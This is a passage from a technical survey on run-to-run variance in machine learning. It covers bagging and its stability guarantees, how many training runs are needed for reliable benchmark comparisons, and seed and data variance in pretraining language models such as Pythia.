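The comparison favours bagging, however, because the five networks in a deep ensemble were all trained on one bootstrap sample, which contains about 63% of the pool, whereas the five networks in each bagging run were together trained on about 99% of it. For a fixed pool, the samples and seeds of all the bagged networks are independent, so $\rho = 0$ and the variance between bagging runs is $\sigma^2/B$ for any learner.

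The typical difference between two bagged predictions should then shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$, falling by 29% with two networks and 55% with five. Prastalo and Jablonka tested this on three datasets where the network predicts a number, such as solubility. The average difference between two runs fell by 29 to 32% with two networks and 55 to 58% with five. Bagging therefore reduced the difference about as much as averaging independent runs must on any fixed pool, and the difference would approach zero as more networks are added.

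When a laboratory collects new data and retrains, it uses a new pool of examples, and bagging cannot average away the differences between pools. The table shows the size of this effect for a learner that outputs the average of its training examples, assuming a pool of 100 examples, each with variance 1.

| Method | Variance between runs on one pool | Variance between runs on fresh pools |
|---|---|---|
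| One model trained on the whole pool | 0 | 0.0100 |
| One model trained on a bootstrap sample | 0.0099 | 0.0199 |
| Five bagged models | 0.0020 | 0.0120 |
| Unlimited bagged models | 0 | 0.0100 |

Bagging five models appears to remove 80% of the variance when measured on one pool. On fresh pools it removes 40%, and it never does better than one model trained on the whole pool. The 40 to 54% cut that Prastalo and Jablonka report probably overstates the benefit on new data, because they did not treat bagging the same way as the deep ensembles. A fairer method would be to draw one bootstrap sample to stand in for a new pool, then draw the five bagging samples from it.

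Bagging can still reduce the variance on fresh pools if the effect of one training example depends on which others are present. Suppose each model trains on a random half of the pool. By a standard result on averages over subsets, averaging over all the halves reduces the variance due to single examples to a half, the variance due to pairs to a quarter, and the variance due to triples to an eighth. All of the averaging learner's variance comes from single examples, and training it once on the whole pool would also halve that variance. The extra benefit of bagging comes from interactions between examples.

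### Stability to the loss of one example

Experiments cannot certify that an arbitrary training procedure is stable, but bagging can make one stable by design. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) prove in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that bagging guarantees stability for any learner whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

They call a procedure $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every dataset of $n$ examples and every input $x$,

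$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Pr_R\big[\,|f(x) - f^{\setminus i}(x)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le \delta,$$

where $f^{\setminus i}$ is the model trained without example $i$. In other words, dropping a randomly chosen example changes the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The definition holds for every dataset, so the examples need not be independent or come from one distribution.

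Let $q$ be the probability that a given example appears in a bagging sample. Soloff and colleagues assume that the sampling treats all examples alike and that including one example never makes another more likely to appear. Bagging with unlimited models is then $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable whenever

$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that bagging without example $i$ is the same as averaging over the samples that happen to omit it. Let $f_r$ be the prediction from sample $r$, averaged over seeds, and $\bar f$ the average over all samples. Then

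$$\bar f - \bar f^{\setminus i} = \frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\bar f - f_r)\,\mathbf{1}\{i \notin r\}\big].$$

An example can therefore have a large effect only if its absence from a sample is correlated with the prediction. The main step of the proof shows that this cannot be true of many examples at once. Suppose that dropping any one of $K$ examples changes the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the direction of the change. Adding up the $K$ changes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

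$$K\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathrm{sd}(f_r)\;\mathrm{sd}\Big(\sum_i s_i\mathbf{1}\{i\notin r\}\Big) \approx \frac{1}{1-q}\cdot\frac12\cdot\sqrt{Kq(1-q)} .$$

Here sd is the standard deviation over samples, which is at most 1/2 for a prediction between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the sum grows only as $\sqrt K$, because the presence of one example is almost independent of that of another. Solving for $K$ gives at most about $q/(4(1-q)\varepsilon^2)$ influential examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

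For ordinary bootstrap samples, $q$ is about 0.632. On BACE, with 968 training molecules, the theorem implies that there are at most 43 molecules whose individual removal would change a given predicted probability by more than 0.1. Soloff and colleagues show, by constructing a learner, that the guarantee is close to the best possible without further assumptions.

The guarantee is weak for small ensembles because, with $B$ models, it adds $\sqrt{(2/B)\log(4/\delta')}$ to $\varepsilon$, where $\delta'$ is an extra failure probability. For five models and $\delta' = 0.05$, this term is 1.3, which exceeds the largest possible change, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the ensembles of five in the chemistry experiment. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 880 models. The guarantee also covers only the averaged probability, so a small change near 0.5 can still flip the predicted label.

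The theorem also does not guarantee stability when the single most influential example is removed. Soloff and colleagues describe a learner that outputs 1 for any input in its training set and 0 otherwise. Bagging this learner gives an output of about 0.632 for a training input, and removing that input from the training set lowers the output to 0. The prediction for a memorised photograph or molecule can drop in the same way.

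Stability to dropping one example does not ensure low variance over whole datasets either. Soloff and colleagues also bound the mean squared change by the right-hand side of their condition. Combined with the Efron–Stein inequality, this limits the data variance to about $q/(4(1-q))$. For half-size samples the limit is 0.25, which is useless because the variance of an output between 0 and 1 can never exceed that. For samples of a tenth of the data the limit is 0.028, but networks trained on so little data may be much less accurate.

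### When bootstrapping lowers accuracy

Image classification experiments show that bagging can reduce accuracy. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, built ensembles of four or five convolutional networks, varying only the seed, only the bootstrap sample, or both.

| Network and data | One network | Different seeds | Different bootstrap samples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
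| CIFAR10-Quick, CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Network in Network, ImageNet | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Changing only the seed gave the most accurate ensemble every time. Lee and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy of bootstrapped ensembles to the 37% of examples that each bootstrap sample omits. To check whether the repeated examples were the cause instead, they trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the training set, and found similar losses in accuracy.

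*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced deep ensembles, recommends training every network on all the data for the same reason. Bagged ensembles also did worse in all the experiments in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024). In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the number of distinct examples and still found no advantage over simpler baselines. Bootstrapping may therefore do worse than changing the seed because each network sees fewer distinct examples, but adjusting for that does not give it an advantage.

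These results are consistent with the stability theorem, because a stable model can still be inaccurate. Training on fewer distinct examples usually raises the bias, which averaging cannot remove. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the same trade-off for bagging in general. Once a learner is stable enough, bagging can reduce variance only slightly, and the bias it adds limits accuracy.

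Bagging should therefore improve accuracy most when a model depends heavily on which examples it is trained on and loses little from training on 37% fewer distinct examples. Changing only the seed should work better for networks that keep improving with more data and vary a lot between seeds, as many image classifiers do.

Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging did not reduce accuracy, but their single networks and deep ensembles also trained on bootstrap samples, so these baselines were missing the same share of the data. The result therefore does not show which case applies to chemistry. A comparison with a deep ensemble trained on the whole pool would measure how much accuracy bagging loses, if any.

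With a large dataset, the samples can also leave out fewer examples. If each network trains on a random 90% of 50,000 images, the theorem still guarantees that at most 225 images (0.45%) can each change a prediction by more than 0.1. This guarantee would again need hundreds of networks.

### Training two networks to agree

Twin-bootstrap trains two networks at the same time, each on its own bootstrap sample, and penalises them for disagreeing. At each step it draws a small batch of molecules from each sample and minimises

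$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{CE}(A;S_A) + \mathrm{CE}(B;S_B) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}(A,B).$$

The first two terms are each network's cross-entropy on its own batch. The consistency loss $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}$ is the symmetric KL divergence between the two networks' predictions on both batches, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The final prediction is the average of the two networks' predictions. With $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to bagging two networks.

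The consistency loss needs no labels, so each network also learns from molecules that are only in the other network's sample. If one network learns a pattern that appears only in its own sample, its predictions will differ from the other's and the consistency loss will rise. A large $\lambda$ therefore favours patterns that both samples support.

On BACE, the flip rate fell from 16.1% to 5.7%, compared with 13.4% for bagging two networks with about the same compute. On the other two BACE splits, it fell from 18.1% to 7.2% and from 12.5% to 5.5%, so the improvement does not depend on one choice of test molecules. Across the datasets, the median rate was 45% lower than with two-network bagging. Like bagging, however, the method draws both samples from the same pool, and each pair of networks is trained on about 86% of the molecules, so the measured rate does not show how much predictions would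 change with a new pool.

The size of the effect also depends on how Prastalo and Jablonka chose the penalty strength $\lambda$. They tried six values from 1 to 300 on BACE and kept the largest whose accuracy was no more than two points below that of a single network. That was 300, the largest value they tried, though they report that a tolerance of half a point would have given 100. They used 300 on the other eight datasets without further tuning.

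On MOF-thermal, that choice lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, well outside the tolerance, so the 14.1-point fall in the flip rate is partly a result of worse predictions. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for this dataset gave an average value of 15, with no loss of accuracy. The flip rate then fell by 9.2 points, slightly less than the 10.5 points from bagging five networks. The tuned averages for the other datasets ranged from 5 on DILI to 424 on AMES.

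The value chosen on BACE, $\lambda = 300$, worked poorly for other kinds of network. A graph network, which takes a molecule's atoms and bonds as input, lost 16 points of accuracy on BACE at this value. Applying the same selection rule to this network gave $\lambda = 10$, which cut its flip rate by 52% without reducing accuracy. ChemBERTa, a language model pretrained on text descriptions of molecules, also needed $\lambda = 10$. With $\lambda = 300$ on BBBP, its flip rate fell from 4.7% to 0.2%, but only because it predicted the more common class for nearly every molecule.

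## Repeated benchmark runs and how far a single run can mislead

Two chemistry classifiers can disagree on many molecules and still have nearly the same accuracy. Most comparisons of training procedures report only a score such as accuracy, often from a single run, so their reliability depends on how much the score varies between runs. This variance is harder to estimate than prediction variance because each run gives only one score, while comparing the predictions of two networks gives thousands of squared differences, one for each test input.

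### How precisely a few runs measure a variance

Suppose $k$ independent runs give scores with sample variance $s^2$, and the true variance is $\sigma^2$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $k-1$ and variance $2(k-1)$. The sample variance is therefore right on average, with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$. Taking the square root roughly halves a small relative error, so the relative error of the standard deviation $s$ is about

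$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(k-1)}} .$$

| Runs | Relative error of $s$ | 95% interval for $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 0.45 to 32 times $s$ |
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.9 times $s$ |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 times $s$ |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 times $s$ |
| 200 | 5% | 0.91 to 1.11 times $s$ |

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used two runs of each of two training methods to calculate how many runs they needed to establish that the methods differed by less than 0.01 on a score between 0 and 1. The variance from those four runs gave an estimate of 12 runs per method. But the 95% interval for the variance was consistent with any number from 4 to about 430, even assuming that both methods had the same variance and normally distributed scores.

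Real scores can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Knopov and Shvai also examined a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. The average accuracy was 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.36 percentage points, but the worst network was 8 points below the median. The excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was 5.4, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. An excess kurtosis of $\kappa$ raises the relative variance of the sample variance $s^2$ over $k$ runs from $2/(k-1)$ to $2/(k-1)+\kappa/k$, so 50 runs would measure this standard deviation to within about 19%, instead of 10% for normal scores. Small samples also tend to miss the bad runs, since ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

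### Data, initial weights and hyperparameters

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of this variation on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule, and two text tasks that used the pretrained language model BERT. They fixed every random choice, then varied one source at a time over 200 training runs. The sources included the data sample, the initial weights, the order of the examples, dropout, and data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

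Data sampling was the largest source of variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the examples. The paper shows the sizes for individual tasks only in a graph. The variances from each source do not add up to the total variance because the sources are not independent.

Another source of variance is the search for hyperparameters, settings such as the step size and weight decay that researchers choose before training. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of three search methods 20 times independently, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the searches caused as much variance as the initial weights.

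The data-sampling experiment changed the test set along with the training set, because each run trained on a bootstrap sample and tested the network on examples left out of that sample. If a network misclassifies a share $e$ of new examples, its accuracy on $n$ random test examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. For an error of 10% and 10,000 examples, this is 0.3 percentage points. On the three classification tasks, this formula alone roughly matched the measured standard deviations. Most of the variance from data sampling therefore probably came from the choice of test examples, and the study does not show how much came from the choice of training examples.

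Bouthillier and colleagues also measured how much precision researchers lose by changing only the initial weights between runs, a common practice. Such runs share their data and hyperparameters, so their scores are correlated. As with deep ensembles, averaging cannot remove the shared part of the variance. On the task where this practice worked best, the average of 100 runs was only about as precise as the average of two fully independent repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search. Changing every source of variation except the hyperparameter search made the average of 100 runs as precise as that of between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. These 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

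They then simulated comparisons between two training procedures. A researcher who judged by one run of each would report an improvement about 10% of the time when there was none, and would miss about 75% of meaningful improvements.

### Lucky seeds

Even on a fixed test set, scores vary between seeds. Keller Jordan, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asked whether a seed with a high score produces a better network or just one that happens to suit the test set. He ran a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0 (untrained), 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 seeds at each length. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

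To test whether seeds that do well on some images also do well on others, he split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After 64 epochs, the runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the second. But after four epochs, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

The networks trained for 64 epochs also made nearly independent errors on different images. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the measured share was 21.83%. Of almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

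If $e_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify test image $i$ and the errors are independent, the variance of the error rate on $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i(1-e_i).$$

For 64 epochs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. The usual binomial formula $e(1-e)/n$ overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5 because it treats all images as equally hard. On a fixed test set, most images are easy and almost every run classifies them correctly.

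The remaining variance comes from differences in true accuracy, the accuracy on unlimited new images from the same distribution. Jordan proves that subtracting the independent-error variance from the measured variance, then multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of true accuracy. Since $0.149^2 - 0.145^2$ is about 0.0012, the standard deviation of true accuracy is about 0.034 points, or 0.033 from the unrounded values. The variance of true accuracy is about a twentieth of the variance of test-set accuracy.

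The subtraction requires a very large number of runs because the two standard deviations differ by less than 3%. With 50 runs, the measured standard deviation could be off by 10%, which would hide the difference. With 60,000 runs, it is off by about 0.3%.

Jordan also explains why the test-set variance is as large as it is, using the calibration property that makes disagreement equal test error. With two classes, the variance of the error on one image is half the rate at which two runs disagree on it, so for a calibrated ensemble it averages half the error rate. When true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the test error is then about

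$$\frac{e}{2n},$$

where $e$ is the average error rate. With an error of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points, and a researcher can predict it without repeating the training. Jordan tested the formula on the 511 ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in the standard deviation between them. For more than two classes, he proves only a lower limit, $e/(nk)$ for $k$ classes.

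These experiments changed only the seed and used the same training photographs in every run, so the 0.033 points measure how much true accuracy varies between seeds on one dataset. A different training set could raise or lower the true accuracy of every seed together, and this design would not detect that.

It hardly mattered which of the random choices controlled by the seed changed. Over 4,000 runs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights changed and 0.160 when the order of the examples and the augmentation changed too. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 made two otherwise identical runs of 128 epochs disagree on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as two runs with different seeds (5.19%).

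True accuracy varied more in some cases, such as short training, one unstable case of fine-tuning a language model, and test images unlike the training images. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Picking the best of many seeds can therefore help on unfamiliar data, but only if the researcher has test data of that kind.

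### When more data makes a score less reliable

Zhan and colleagues changed both the training set and the seed in every run, with training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples. They used six regression datasets and gave every method the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks predicted a distribution for each answer instead of a single number. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the distribution is from the true answer, so lower is better.

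On a robot-arm dataset, a single network trained to predict both a mean and a variance became worse and less consistent as its training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, while a network with Monte Carlo dropout improved steadily. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the score over 50 runs.

| Training examples | Learned mean and variance | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
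| 200 | 0.65 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.00 |

At 500 examples, only 14% of the single network's runs scored within 10% of their mean. The standard deviation was about 30 times larger at 500 examples than at 1,000, a difference too large to be an error in the estimated variance. The variance also peaked at 500 examples when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 runs. Overlap between the training sets matters little here, because two sets of 500 drawn from the pool of 5,735 share about 9% of their examples.

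On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, the worst training set size was 100 examples, where only 5.9% of runs, or three out of 50, were within 10% of the mean. Zhan and colleagues report that a typical single run at this size was off by 93.6% of the mean, but their table gives a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which implies about 50%. On a dataset of electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, none of the 50 runs with 20 examples was within 10% of the mean. A few very bad runs can pull the mean away from the typical result, so even an accurate mean may not be close to the result of any actual run.

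Zhan and colleagues suspect that the loss function is part of the cause. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the loss on an answer $y$ is

$$\frac12\log v + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v},$$

and its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $-(y-\mu)/v$. A network can therefore lower its loss on a badly predicted example by raising $v$, but this also shrinks the gradient that would correct $\mu$. If the prediction is off by 2, the gradient has size 2 when $v = 1$ but only 0.5 when $v = 4$. Some runs may get stuck with poor means and large variances.

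To test this, they replaced the loss with β-NLL, a modified version that divides the gradient by $\sqrt v$ instead of $v$. In the example with $v = 4$, this raises the gradient from 0.5 to 1. They compared this change with three others on the robot-arm dataset, measuring how closely the fall in variance followed a smooth power law as the training set grew.

| Change | Fit to a power law ($R^2$) | Variance peak removed |
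|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | No |
| Best of 5 restarts | 0.54 | No |
| Best of 10 restarts | 0.58 | No |
| Four times as many epochs | 0.51 | No |
| Modified loss | 0.95 | Yes |

The modified loss also removed the peaks on the Seoul and Tetouan datasets. The peaks did not appear on four classification datasets, where networks do not predict a variance. The comparison with dropout is weaker evidence, because Zhan and colleagues describe the dropout networks as having no learned variance but list the same two outputs for all the networks in their implementation details. They also suggest a second cause, the extra sensitivity of networks near the interpolation threshold, and their experiments cannot separate the two causes.

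### What training logs add

Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested whether measurements recorded during training could give researchers more information from each run, which would be useful when runs take a lot of compute. He trained three image classifiers on three datasets, with 50 seeds for each combination, for 450 runs in total. The classifiers were ResNet-18, a convolutional network; ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network; and ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy in percentage points.

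| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The value for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is close to the 0.149 points that Jordan measured for a smaller ResNet. Like Jordan, Huang changed only the seed, so these values do not include the effect of a new training set.

His method uses the loss on held-out validation examples after the first third of the epochs. If a run's early loss was worse than usual for that network, some of its low final accuracy was predictable, and the method subtracts that part. If $\rho$ is the correlation between early loss and final accuracy, this removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance. But estimating the relationship from the same few runs adds back a share of roughly $1/k$ for $k$ runs, so the method helps only if $\rho^2$ is larger than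 about $1/k$.

With 50 runs per network, the method narrowed the confidence intervals for eight of the nine differences between networks, by 1.9% to 8.8%, and widened the ninth by 1.4%. With ten runs per network, it widened all nine. The largest narrowing cut the margin of error from 0.158 to 0.144 points, about as much as ten more runs per network would have. The networks in that comparison differed by 9.3 points, so the extra precision did not change the conclusion.

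Huang also searched the hundreds of measurements in each set of logs for the one most correlated with final accuracy. This increased the variance in six of the nine cases, because with so many candidates some correlate with accuracy by chance.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two training procedures have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ between runs, and a researcher wants to detect a true difference $\Delta$ in their average scores. With a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number of runs for each procedure is about

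$$k = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are points of the normal distribution that correspond to these two probabilities.

Suppose a modified ResNet-18 might improve accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.2 points. If the original and modified networks both have the standard deviation of 0.24 that Huang measured, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.1152/0.04 = 22.6$, or 23 runs of each. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would require about 91 runs of each, and detecting 0.5 points would require about four.

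The same formula applies when the randomness comes from evaluation instead of training. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement in an AI agent takes nine runs of each agent, or 15 for a 95% chance of detection. These runs test the same trained agents repeatedly, so they do not measure how much scores would vary with retraining.

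The estimate of 23 runs applies only to the training set and test set that Huang used. A researcher who wants to know whether the modification helps on new training data has to draw a new training set for each run and measure the standard deviation again. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both versions the same training set and test set in each pair of runs, because the effects of the shared data then cancel in the difference between their results.

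The formula also assumes that the standard deviation is known. If 0.24 came from a pilot of five runs of each version, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 11 to 83, based on the 95% interval for the true variance. Knopov and Shvai tested this kind of planning on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks. They used a pilot of five runs per method to decide how many runs they needed for an 80% chance of confirming that two identical methods perform equally well. About two thirds of the pilots gave too low a number, and the experiments succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time.

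Planning with an 80% upper confidence bound on the variance, instead of the estimate itself, raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%. With five runs of each version, the bound is 1.74 times the estimate, so the ResNet-18 comparison would need 40 runs of each version instead of 23.

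## Language models pretrained and fine-tuned more than once

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It takes so much compute that developers seldom do it twice with the same settings. The public Pythia models were each trained on about 300 billion tokens and range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so one run of the largest model takes about as much compute as 29 runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

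Two runs are still enough to compare predictions, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position in a text. As with image classifiers, a few runs are much less useful for estimating the spread of a benchmark score, and almost useless for estimating how often a run fails badly.

### Fifty pretraining runs on one body of text

To study how much pretraining varies between runs, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained 45 more Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Including the original runs, there are ten per size. By the rule above, the 45 new runs took about half as much compute as one run of the 12-billion-parameter model. Earlier collections covered fewer sizes, and a set of ten runs with 7 billion parameters is not public.

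Every run used the same text, a collection called the Pile. The seed changed the initial weights and the order of the text. It also changed how the software split the text into training sequences, because it shuffles whole documents before joining and dividing them. The runs therefore show seed variance for one training set, including any interaction between seed and data, but not data variance. Some runs of the 160-million-parameter model change only the initial weights or only the data order, and Nishida and colleagues included these when they tracked which kinds of text had the most influence.

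Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On four of them, models of every size did no better than guessing. On the other four, larger models scored higher, and models of the same size trained with different seeds scored about the same.

Individual answers were less consistent. The study measures agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the share of questions on which the runs give the same answer and $c$ is the share expected by chance. For most of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5 on two science benchmarks. If chance agreement is 25%, as with answers spread evenly over four options, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, a class-flip rate of 37.5%. Around step 1,000, when the models had learned little, $\kappa$ was higher, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues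 suspect that all the runs were giving the same wrong default answers at that point.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for models of their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs whose training loss suddenly spiked. To find out when these runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model that assigns each saved checkpoint to one of five states, based on properties of the weights such as their size and spread. Normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The outliers left this order long before their accuracy fell, and later returned to an earlier state.

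This would give developers little chance to stop a bad run early, because predictions of final accuracy became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The nearly perfect fit on complete runs at the largest size ($R^2 = 0.99$) is weak evidence, because that regression used five state counts to explain ten scores, two of them from the bad runs.

Ten runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since two failures in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The original release had one run at this size, which was normal, so nobody could have known from that run alone that others would fail.

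### How far apart two seeds are during training

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the expected KL divergence between two runs' next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts. This compares the full probabilities, whereas benchmarks record only the answer a model ranks highest. The expected divergence is never smaller than the KL form of variance used for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, and it is about twice as large when the runs are close.

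The study used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The divergence between seeds went through four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | Tokens by their overall frequency |
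| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Tokens that depend on the context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly, depending on size | Context used increasingly well |

Every model's loss fell throughout, even in the third phase. The runs therefore got closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from each other. Similarly, as Yang and colleagues' ResNets widened towards the variance peak, their variance rose while their total error fell.

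In the last phase, larger models became similar to each other faster than smaller ones did. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started, when their predictions were all nearly uniform. The five seeds include one of the two outliers at the largest size, which, if it had any effect, probably made the largest models look less alike than normal runs are.

By the end of training, models with different seeds made similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "would". Their predictions varied more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and those for rare tokens differed more at the end of training than at the start. Divergence was also low for tokens that were very easy for the trained model to predict.

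Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Another family of language models had no checkpoints from early in training, so they could see only the last two phases there. They connect the start of the fourth phase with the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that continue patterns found earlier in the text. But the step size also stops rising and begins to fall at around step 2,000, which could also explain the start of this phase. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the gradual increase in step size may have affected the early phases.

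### Pretraining on different documents

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained language models on different samples of documents. They mainly wanted to know whether models do better on benchmarks whose word frequencies resemble those of the training text, so they had to check that their results did not depend on which documents they drew.

In one check, a 400-million-parameter model was trained on each of five random subsets of three web collections, with 8.5 billion tokens per subset. Accuracy differed little between subsets of the same collection. Only these differences count as data variance, because changing the collection changes the distribution that the examples come from.

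In a second check, Kim and colleagues measured the effects of document choice and training seed separately. They trained models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. They first fixed the training seed and selected documents with three different seeds, then fixed the documents and used three different training seeds. The training seed set the initial weights, the data order and dropout. They selected documents either uniformly at random or with DSIR, which samples at random but favours documents resembling the benchmarks. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

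| Parameters | Collection and selection method | Different documents | Different training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | DCLM, DSIR | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1.34 billion | FineWeb-Edu, DSIR | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 1.34 billion | FineWeb-Edu, random | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 3.33 billion | DCLM, DSIR | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 3.33 billion | FineWeb-Edu, DSIR | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 3.33 billion | FineWeb-Edu, random | 0.45 | 0.09 |

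Each number comes from three runs, so no single row shows which source of variance matters more. Averaging the variances over the six rows gives a standard deviation of 0.38 points for documents and 0.32 for training seeds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the notation used for random-feature models, the first column estimates $V_S + V_{SR}$ and the second $V_R + V_{SR}$, here for a score rather than for predictions. Kim and colleagues did not change both seeds independently, so the interaction $V_{SR}$ is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the smaller of the two columns' variances. The total standard deviation is therefore between 0.38 and 0.50 points, and changing only the training seed would have understated it by up to about a third.

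The values in the first column are too small because the selections share documents. On the DCLM collection, DSIR selected about 300 million of 630 million documents, so two selections would share about half their documents. Two random selections of a fifth of a collection would share only about a fifth of their documents.

These spreads are small compared with the study's main effect. Selecting documents whose words match the benchmarks raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.8 to 3.6 points over random selection. But accuracy on individual benchmarks varied much more than the average. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation across three training seeds reached 4.3 points.

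### Fine-tuning on different examples

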